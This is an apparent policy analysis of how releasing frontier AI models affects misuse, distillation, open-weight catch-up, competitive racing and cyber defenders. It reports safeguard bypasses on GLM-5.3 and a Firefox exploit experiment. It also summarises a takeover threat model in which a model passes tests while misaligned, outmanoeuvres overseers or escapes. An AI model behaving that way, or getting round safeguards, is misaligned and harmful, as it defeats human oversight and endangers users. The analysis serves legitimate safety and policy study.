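| Weakest, open-weight | 100 | 100% | 3 percentage points | 3 |

The filtered public model leads to five times as many attacks as the in-house one, even though its filters stop 90% of the people who try. The filters would have to stop 98% for the two models to lead to the same number of attacks. The open-weight model is the least capable of the three but leads to 30 times as many attacks as the most capable one.

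Expected harm also depends on how much damage each attack does, which can reverse the order. If an attack with the in-house model did ten times as much damage as one with the filtered public model, the in-house model would be the more dangerous of the two. If neither public model helped with designing a pathogen, u would be zero for both, and the number of users would make no difference. The argument is therefore strongest for crimes such as hacking, which many people want to commit and a less capable model can help with.

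Because u is measured against the tools people already have, a company that releases a model no better than existing public ones adds little to the risk of misuse. For this risk, a new release should be compared with other released models, because criminals cannot use a rival's stronger in-house model.

A weaker model has already shown worrying abilities. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In October, it scored 160 on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while the best closed models on the market, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, nevertheless got GLM-5.3 to break into the Firefox browser. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users,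 and the model worked out the flaws from the fixes. It then built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

The method worked on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. But they had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests, and they spent about as much again on similar attacks on Google Chrome, all of which failed. A criminal starting from nothing would need more than $1,000, but once somebody has a working method, others may be able to reuse it cheaply.

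Some open-weight models also cost far less to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

### What other developers gain from a release

Other developers can train their own models on a public model's answers, which is called distillation. They send the public model many prompts, record its answers, and train their own model to produce similar text. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the second model can learn ways of approaching a problem as well as the solutions. Because distillation doesn't require the weights, outsiders can distil any model they can query, but not one that only its developer's staff can use.

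On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that, "likely with Chinese government awareness", the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, used resellers to get around geographic restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but they describe these campaigns as the core of the companies' AI development and say the campaigns make that development much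 faster and cheaper.

When a White House memo made a similar accusation in April, China denied it. Its embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to TechRadar, the embassy also said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". These general denials came before the agencies published their more detailed allegations.

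It is hard to say how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. According to the White House memo, distilled models do not match the original's full performance and only appear comparable on some tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the newer model's strength to Z.ai being very good at building models. The company also let GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it did not have to copy this skill from anyone. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time, but it is unlikely to explain all of their progress.

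Developers can also use a rival's public model in their own research, for example to write training code or analyse experiments. Access to the best closed models seems to matter for this kind of work. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including data analysis and research design. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standards.

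Suppose a company's researchers work 1.3 times as fast with the best open-weight model as they would without AI, and 1.7 times as fast with a newly released closed model. Over six months, the release gives them (1.7 − 1.3) × 6 = 2.4 extra months of progress, measured at their pace without AI. Every developer with access could gain something similar, although some would make the same discoveries. The company that released the model can limit this help with filters like the one on Claude Fable 5, but not if it publishes the weights without restrictions.

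Finally, competitors can learn from how a public model behaves. They can measure which tasks it does well and how much its answers improve with more computing time, then look for a training method with the same effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first released a model trained to reason at length. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek also used distillation to train R1, so it isn't clear how much the company learned by observation. A company can reveal some of the same information without a release, for instance by announcing an impressive test result.

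### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Estimates made in 2026 mostly put the open-weight lag at three to seven months. The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of capability. Epoch AI used its own general index and, in a separate study, its cybersecurity index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, compared both general and cybersecurity abilities.

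Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. A lag in months then corresponds to a ratio of task lengths:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If task lengths doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.8.

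| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Average since January | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
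| Mozilla, September | Trend across models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 3 months |

Some of the differences come from the date on which the lag was measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model hadn't changed. Epoch AI likewise measured its cybersecurity figure from October, but GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, so its lag on release was more like four to six months.

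The lag also depends on which model is measured. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model's lag can also vary by task. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general capability, and AISI found it closer on short tasks than on long attacks, though it considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also didn't make a special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

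It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found a lag of six to ten months for models from most of 2025, and four to seven months in 2026. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026.

Researchers also disagree about which closed models to count. Raschka includes only publicly available ones and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. In early December, Anthropic's strongest in-house model was about three months ahead of the best public model. If that lead is added to its lag behind public models, Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably about six months behind the frontier. This estimate is rough because the lead and the lag come from different indices.

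### Copies that nobody can withdraw

If these estimates hold, a model that anyone can download will match a new closed model about three to seven months after the closed model's release. The closed model's developer can withdraw its own model, but not someone else's open-weight model. At first, most people would need to rent computers to run such a model. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 study that found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. An attacker might then not need to deal with any company that could notice the misuse.

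In this sense, uncontrolled copies become a matter of time once a model is released. But other developers may reach the same capabilities without that release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic kept those abilities from the general public, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar ones by the end of August. Z.ai might have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale in April and was also a big advance in cybersecurity, but it also did its own training for these skills.

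If a company delays a release by six months, open-weight copies could arrive up to six months later than they otherwise would. The more their developers relied on distillation rather than their own research, the longer the delay would be. Studies of the lag between frontier and open-weight models can't show how much developers rely on distillation, because they record only release dates. In April, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, the lag should grow.

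### Filters, theft and defenders

A company can release a model while filtering its most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so a release does not have to increase misuse much, but this depends heavily on how good the filters are. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and the same techniques never worked against the protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards easily. AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

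Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but critics said these systems would be harder to enforce once people could download and alter the model.

Good filters weaken the case against releasing a closed model, but they don't necessarily stop its abilities from spreading. If a filter blocks only requests about hacking, a competitor can still distil the model's general programming skills and then train its own model to find software flaws. To prevent this, the filters would also have to detect distillation.

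Theft is another way for an unreleased model to reach people who would misuse it. If the thief keeps the weights secret, only one group gains access, while a release can give access to millions of people. If the thief published the weights, the released frontier would jump to the stolen model's level.

Defenders can use released models too. Z.ai argued that advanced security tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can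 adapt.

The Firefox experiment suggests that open-weight models can help both defenders and attackers. The researchers reported an unknown flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Mozilla fixed it. But the attacks also relied on published fixes that had not yet reached users, so the fixes temporarily showed attackers where to look. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, which may still be too slow against a model that needs less than two days for an attack. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

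In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the cyber risk from open models after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October. He took the strain on security teams as a sign that people were responding as they should. Defenders have a much better chance against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because a company can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

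## What makes rival developers speed up

A release may also make other developers work faster, quite apart from anything they copy. This race effect is the second main argument for defining the frontier by released models, and it has three premises:

1. Developers move faster or accept more risk when they believe they are falling behind.
2. They form that belief mainly from rivals' products, which take customers and attract investors.
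3. A model that stays in-house has no customers and shows outsiders nothing.

Products have caused the clearest reactions from rival developers so far. If rivals react only to products, a company can train the strongest model in the world without intensifying the race, as long as it doesn't sell the model. But outsiders often learn a lot about in-house models, because companies announce them, publish their scores and sometimes leak them.

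### How people behave when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified AI race. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

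Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more cautious than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. But in the fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, though the statistical support for this was weaker.

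The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The results give some support to the idea that a visible rival makes people take risks. They don't show how people behave when a rival's progress is hidden, because the players saw what their opponents had done.

### What a rival can react to

| Signal | Does it need a release? | Example |
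|---|---|---|
| A product that takes customers | Yes | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Published test scores | No | The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| An announcement without a release | No | Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| A leak | No | A draft blog post about Mythos, March 2026 |
| A rumour or guess | No | Talk of solved mathematics problems, September 2026 |

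A successful product puts the most direct pressure on competitors, because they lose money until they can match it. Evaluation scores can also show them that they are behind. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that results on dangerous abilities often correlate with a model's general capability, so a competitor who saw them might decide to sacrifice safety to catch up. It suggested that developers could report only whether a model had passed certain thresholds, and set these high enough to avoid revealing detail.

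Anthropic published a lot about Mythos Preview, including a system card that reported a "striking leap" on many tests. A Chinese technology commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, observed that Anthropic was withholding its strongest model while "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

### ChatGPT and the first Claude

Anthropic had the first version of Claude several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but kept it in-house for safety research. Anthropic says it also generally did not publish its capabilities work, because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it tried to be careful even about demonstrating what its models could do. There is no public report of a competitor changing its plans that year because of Claude.

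ChatGPT had a very different effect, especially on Google, which had its own language models but had been more cautious about releasing them to the public. Fortune (2023) reported that an internal memo told one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Google launched a test version of its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out.

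Google also seems to have accepted more risk. ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* cites a January New York Times report that the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it took when releasing AI. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found Google had overruled an internal risk assessment in March. Employees had called Bard a liar and warned that its advice on landing a plane or scuba diving could hurt people. Bloomberg attributed the push to release Bard at least partly to ChatGPT and its integration with Bing.

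This is strong evidence for the race effect, because Google's memo named the product it was responding to. Google already knew about language models, but ChatGPT posed a new threat to its search business. A model that OpenAI had kept in-house would not have posed that threat.

Chinese developers also "scrambled" to build and release models after ChatGPT, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. The cause is less clear for these developers, because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China only a month before ChatGPT's release, which gave China another reason to worry about falling behind.

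If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, a race like the one that followed ChatGPT might have started a few months sooner, or Claude might have attracted far less attention than ChatGPT did. Holding Claude back could delay the race only until another company released something similar, which OpenAI did that November.

Three years later, OpenAI was under pressure. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red" to put more resources into improving ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI delayed other projects, including its plans for advertising. OpenAI was reacting to a competing product, but moving staff from advertising to ChatGPT does not necessarily mean training a stronger model sooner.

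### DeepSeek R1

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its app became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the model impressive, particularly for its price, and wrote, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Companies rarely admit so directly that a competitor has changed their release schedule.

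The rest of Altman's post suggests a limited change. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* quotes him as saying that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its existing research roadmap. BGR guessed that the earlier releases might involve o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, R1 sped up the released frontier without necessarily affecting the existing one. That could still be harmful, because an earlier launch may leave less time for safety tests.

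DeepSeek also published R1's weights. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that August. R1 may have been one reason, though many other things could have influenced the decision in the intervening seven months.

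A rule that only forbids surpassing the best public model would probably have allowed DeepSeek's R1, which was not clearly stronger than OpenAI's best product. Competitors still had good reason to worry about R1's low price and sudden popularity. A company can therefore intensify a race without advancing the frontier, whether that means the most capable model released or the most capable one that exists.

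### Mythos Preview

The public could not use Mythos Preview, so reactions to it are a better test of whether an unreleased model can intensify the race. Fortune (2026) revealed the model on 26 March, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft blog post about it in a publicly accessible data store. Sharecast News (2026) reported that American cybersecurity shares fell sharply the next day. Investors were reacting to a model that Anthropic had not yet announced or put on sale.

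OpenAI took several steps in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April:

- On 14 April it expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security workers, and introduced a model for them called GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- On 23 April it released GPT-5.5 to the public.
- On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- On 22 June it updated that model, which by then rivalled Mythos, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

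There is little evidence that OpenAI was rushing to catch up. It had started the access programme in February. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the announcement of 14 April, does not mention Mythos and describes the new model as preparation for stronger ones due over the next few months. Fortune (2026) had reported four days earlier that OpenAI was preparing a model called "Spud" that could match Mythos in cybersecurity. Given how long pretraining takes, OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.5 well before 7 April, so Mythos could have changed the launch date but can't have been the reason OpenAI built the model.

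Axios made the same mistake at the time when it first reported that OpenAI would stagger the release of its next model, which made it look as if OpenAI was copying Anthropic. The corrected version, *Scoop* (2026), explains that the limited release applied only to a separate cybersecurity product.

OpenAI presented its policy as an alternative to Anthropic's. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to approve thousands of individuals to use its own cyber tools. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). If Anthropic's caution affected OpenAI, it may have encouraged the company to widen access rather than train stronger models.

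Chinese reactions are also hard to interpret. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC, quoted by ChinaTalk, complained that Chinese companies were excluded from Anthropic's partner programme and would have to develop comparable technology on their own. In August, Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reported that ByteDance was developing a model to rival Mythos. But ByteDance would probably want to match the world's best model however it learned of that model. By then Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, so ByteDance may have been responding to a released product.

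### When a safety warning alarms competitors

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) concludes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out, someone would have to compare what OpenAI did with what it had planned before the announcement, and separate faster work on capabilities from wider access for defenders.

Ding also uses game theory to show how even a warning without scores or technical details could speed up a competitor. Laboratory A finds that its model has a dangerous ability and decides whether to warn the public, which would let defenders protect themselves. Laboratory B cannot see how advanced A is, but knows that such findings are more common in advanced projects.

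In Ding's numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 units to B if A has reached an important technical milestone, and nothing otherwise. It costs B 3 units, plus another 3 if the danger is real. After a warning, B's expected gain from speeding up is therefore

10m − 6

where m is the probability that A has reached the milestone. B gains by speeding up if m is above 60%.

Without news from A, m is only 22%, so B keeps to its planned pace. Among laboratories that have found a dangerous ability, 70% have reached the milestone. If they all had to publish their findings, m would be 70% after a warning, and B would speed up every time. But advanced laboratories lose more when a rival chases them, so they warn less often when they have a choice. In one version of the example, 18% of the advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others. After a warning,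 m is then exactly 60%, and B speeds up about 61% of the time.

The warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident in this version, because the extra protection outweighs the extra haste. If A can also warn defenders confidentially, B speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large, even though a confidential warning gives less protection than a public one.

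Ding chose these numbers for illustration, so they don't measure how strongly OpenAI or anyone else would react. But the mechanism is plausible. A public warning gives competitors a reason to be careful and a reason to hurry, and a company may cause rivals to speed up without releasing anything. Altman called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing", which suggests that he saw it partly as an advertisement for Anthropic's technology.

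### A rumour about mathematics

The best-documented case of a developer reacting to something other than a product came in September 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, these rumours and a "step change" in its own internal model inspired it to try the model on all the open problems. Altman said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

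The AI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first of them. They produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, and Axios reports that the computing cost millions of dollars. OpenAI spent this money because of a rumour, before any competitor had announced or released the results.

However, OpenAI already had the model and used the rumour as a reason to test it. Nothing in its account suggests that it trained a stronger model sooner or skipped any safety work. The episode shows that rumours can change a leading developer's actions within days, but it is weaker evidence that rumours make dangerous models arrive sooner.

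### Could matching the leader slow the race?

Releasing a strong model might also reduce the pressure to race. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post, used this argument to defend Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, which some critics thought broke a promise. If OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices, and investors would fund it heavily. If several companies had comparable models, investors could not tell which would win, and competition would reduce everyone's future profits. The post roughly illustrated the effect by suggesting that OpenAI, once it had an equal, might attract no more than a third of the investment it would as a monopolist.

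If this is right, a company that matches the leader without passing it could reduce the leader's power and slow its research. That would be a good reason to let cautious companies catch up to the released frontier instead of staying well behind it.

The post itself raises the objection that more companies at the frontier would make it harder to agree to stop. It answers that the companies were unlikely to agree anyway, so only governments could bring about a pause. That answer was reasonable in 2024 but is less convincing now that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly discussing common limits, because each additional company at the frontier would also have to agree.

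The prediction about investment also looks doubtful. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking share offerings, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A monopolist might have raised more, but close competition did not leave either company short of money. A leader can also respond to competition by working harder, as OpenAI did after Gemini 3.

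There may also be little monopoly left to weaken. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. One more comparable model probably matters less to investors now than it would have when GPT-4 was far ahead.

### Leads that competitors cannot see

Secrecy prevents a reaction only if competitors underestimate the lead or don't suspect there is one. Suppose a company's in-house model is three months ahead. A competitor that believes the lead is one month may carry on as planned, while one that believes it is a year may skip safety tests to catch up. Revealing the true figure would alarm the first competitor and reassure the second.

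Developers probably underestimate their rivals less often now, because they know those rivals use stronger models in-house than they sell. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the perception that an adversary is months from a breakthrough could destabilise international relations, because rivals would "act on rumors rather than facts". The warning concerns much more powerful AI, but governments are already suspicious of models they cannot use. In August 2026, The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that Chinese officials thought models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic had denied China access. Beijing had no immediate plans to act against American developers but was working on possible countermeasures.

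The United States could soon face the same uncertainty about China. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a possible future in which a Chinese equivalent of Mythos stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours about it. American officials and companies would have to guess how capable it was, and some would have an interest in overestimating it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is in turn likely to promote secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A Chinese business publication quoted by ChinaTalk predicts that if companies stop selling their best models, trailing developers will find it harder to learn even how those models solve problems, and the leading companies will become still more secretive to prevent leaks.

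An outside evaluator could prevent competitors' wilder guesses about a company's in-house model by publishing roughly how many months ahead it is, without revealing how the company built it. This would help most when the lead is smaller than competitors fear, but a report of a larger lead would give them a reason to speed up.

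## Holding back release while development continues

If a company delays a release but keeps training stronger models, the gap widens between the most capable model that exists and the most capable one released. Some people think this growing gap is dangerous in itself, because it leaves everyone outside the company further behind.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 note, makes this argument. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The note is mainly about the danger of AI taking control, either in pursuit of goals no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group.

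### A check that comes too late

The argument starts from a simplified cycle:

1. A company lets its staff use a new model, which does AI research but is not available to the public.
2. The model builds a more capable successor and, in doing so, largely determines the successor's goals.
3. The company releases the successor. If it wants to take control and is able to, it does.
4. If not, the company puts the successor to work on research, and the cycle repeats.

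According to the note, a safety test just before release would probably come too late to prevent the catastrophe in this cycle, even though the catastrophe follows a release. A system capable of taking over might behave well in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competition might push the company to release such a useful system anyway. The system could also escape, or a thief could copy its weights.

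*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. In the scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a superintelligence with the wrong goals. By that December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have intervened.

This part of the argument supports checks before a model starts doing research. It doesn't show that an earlier release would help, since Anthropic's staff could have used Claude Mythos Preview the same way if the public also had access. The case for earlier release depends on what outsiders would do with the model.

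The author expects broad access to the newest models to bring large benefits. People who use these models understand better what AI can do, which gives society more time to react. Broad access also makes it harder for one group to hold all the power. Outside researchers could study stronger models and use them for safety work, and other people could use them to reason and coordinate better. The author guesses that a limited release to chosen partners misses most of these benefits.

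*Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the same delay could cost outsiders more as progress speeds up. It uses forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model of how many times faster AI would make software research:

| Date | Company staff with the newest model | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
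| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a three-month delay, the staff's advantage over outsiders grows from about 1.4-fold to 20-fold in less than a year. These forecasts assume an extreme acceleration that may never happen. According to the post, they also probably exaggerate outsiders' disadvantage, because many outsiders work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software. If progress continued at a steady pace, a three-month delay would remain a fairly modest handicap.

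The note recommends that companies and governments not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author calls this tentative, is "far from confident" that policies which delay release do more harm than good, and could easily change their mind. The AI Futures Project would rather slow everything down. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

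### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of its hacking skills. The decision was voluntary, and Anthropic notes in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. In May the company said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It hoped Project Glasswing would let defenders fix important software before attackers had similar tools.

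According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, about 50 large partner organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

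Progress was much slower for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible findings in open-source projects. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% to be real, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The company had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%.

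VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic's count of 629 includes every patch it knows of, even if the maintainer never replied. Neither figure includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco made quietly in their own products.

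The low share of fixes also reflects how recent many of the reports are. More than 60% of the entries in the ledger had appeared since early September, so maintainers had had little time to deal with them. Some reports were also wrong. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. But in *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports at once about the program radare2 and finding no false positives. One person maintains radare2 as a hobby, so even accurate reports can be overwhelming.

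AI has not yet removed this bottleneck. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six serious vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the program's normal behaviour unchanged.

Defenders also did well with Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. This somewhat weakens the case for exclusive access. The head start clearly helped companies that had staff ready to use it, but for much open-source software, a longer one would help only if more people were available to write and check fixes.

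### When a head start protects people

Releasing a model to attackers and defenders at the same time may favour attackers, because defenders have more to do. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, publish it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or infer it from the published patch, and build a working attack.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory to model this contest in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They find that defenders gain from having a better model than attackers, but that giving both sides a better model does not help defenders and can hurt them. Giving defenders early access before public release therefore works better than releasing the model immediately or withholding it from both sides. Their estimates of how much each model helps came from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more convincing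 than any particular number.

Defenders' lead over attackers is what protects people here, whereas the AI Futures note is about the developer's lead over everyone else. A model kept entirely in-house does not help outside defenders. Project Glasswing gave defenders a lead in cybersecurity, but it did little to reduce the developer's lead, because partners could use Mythos Preview only for security work.

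The timing also has to work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

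μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4. Commey's illustrative value for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, or about one year on average. A nine-week head start, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Claude Fable 5, gives the defender a 46% chance. Six months gives 74%, and an unlimited delay gives only 81%. If attackers need five months on average, about as long as the open-weight GLM-5.3 took to appear with similar skills, the chance with a six-month head start falls to 60%.

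Delaying release can favour attackers, because a state agency may be able to steal the model or buy access through intermediaries while a small hospital has to wait. But a criminal with no other way to get such a model gains almost the full benefit of a public release. Commey models four policies and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

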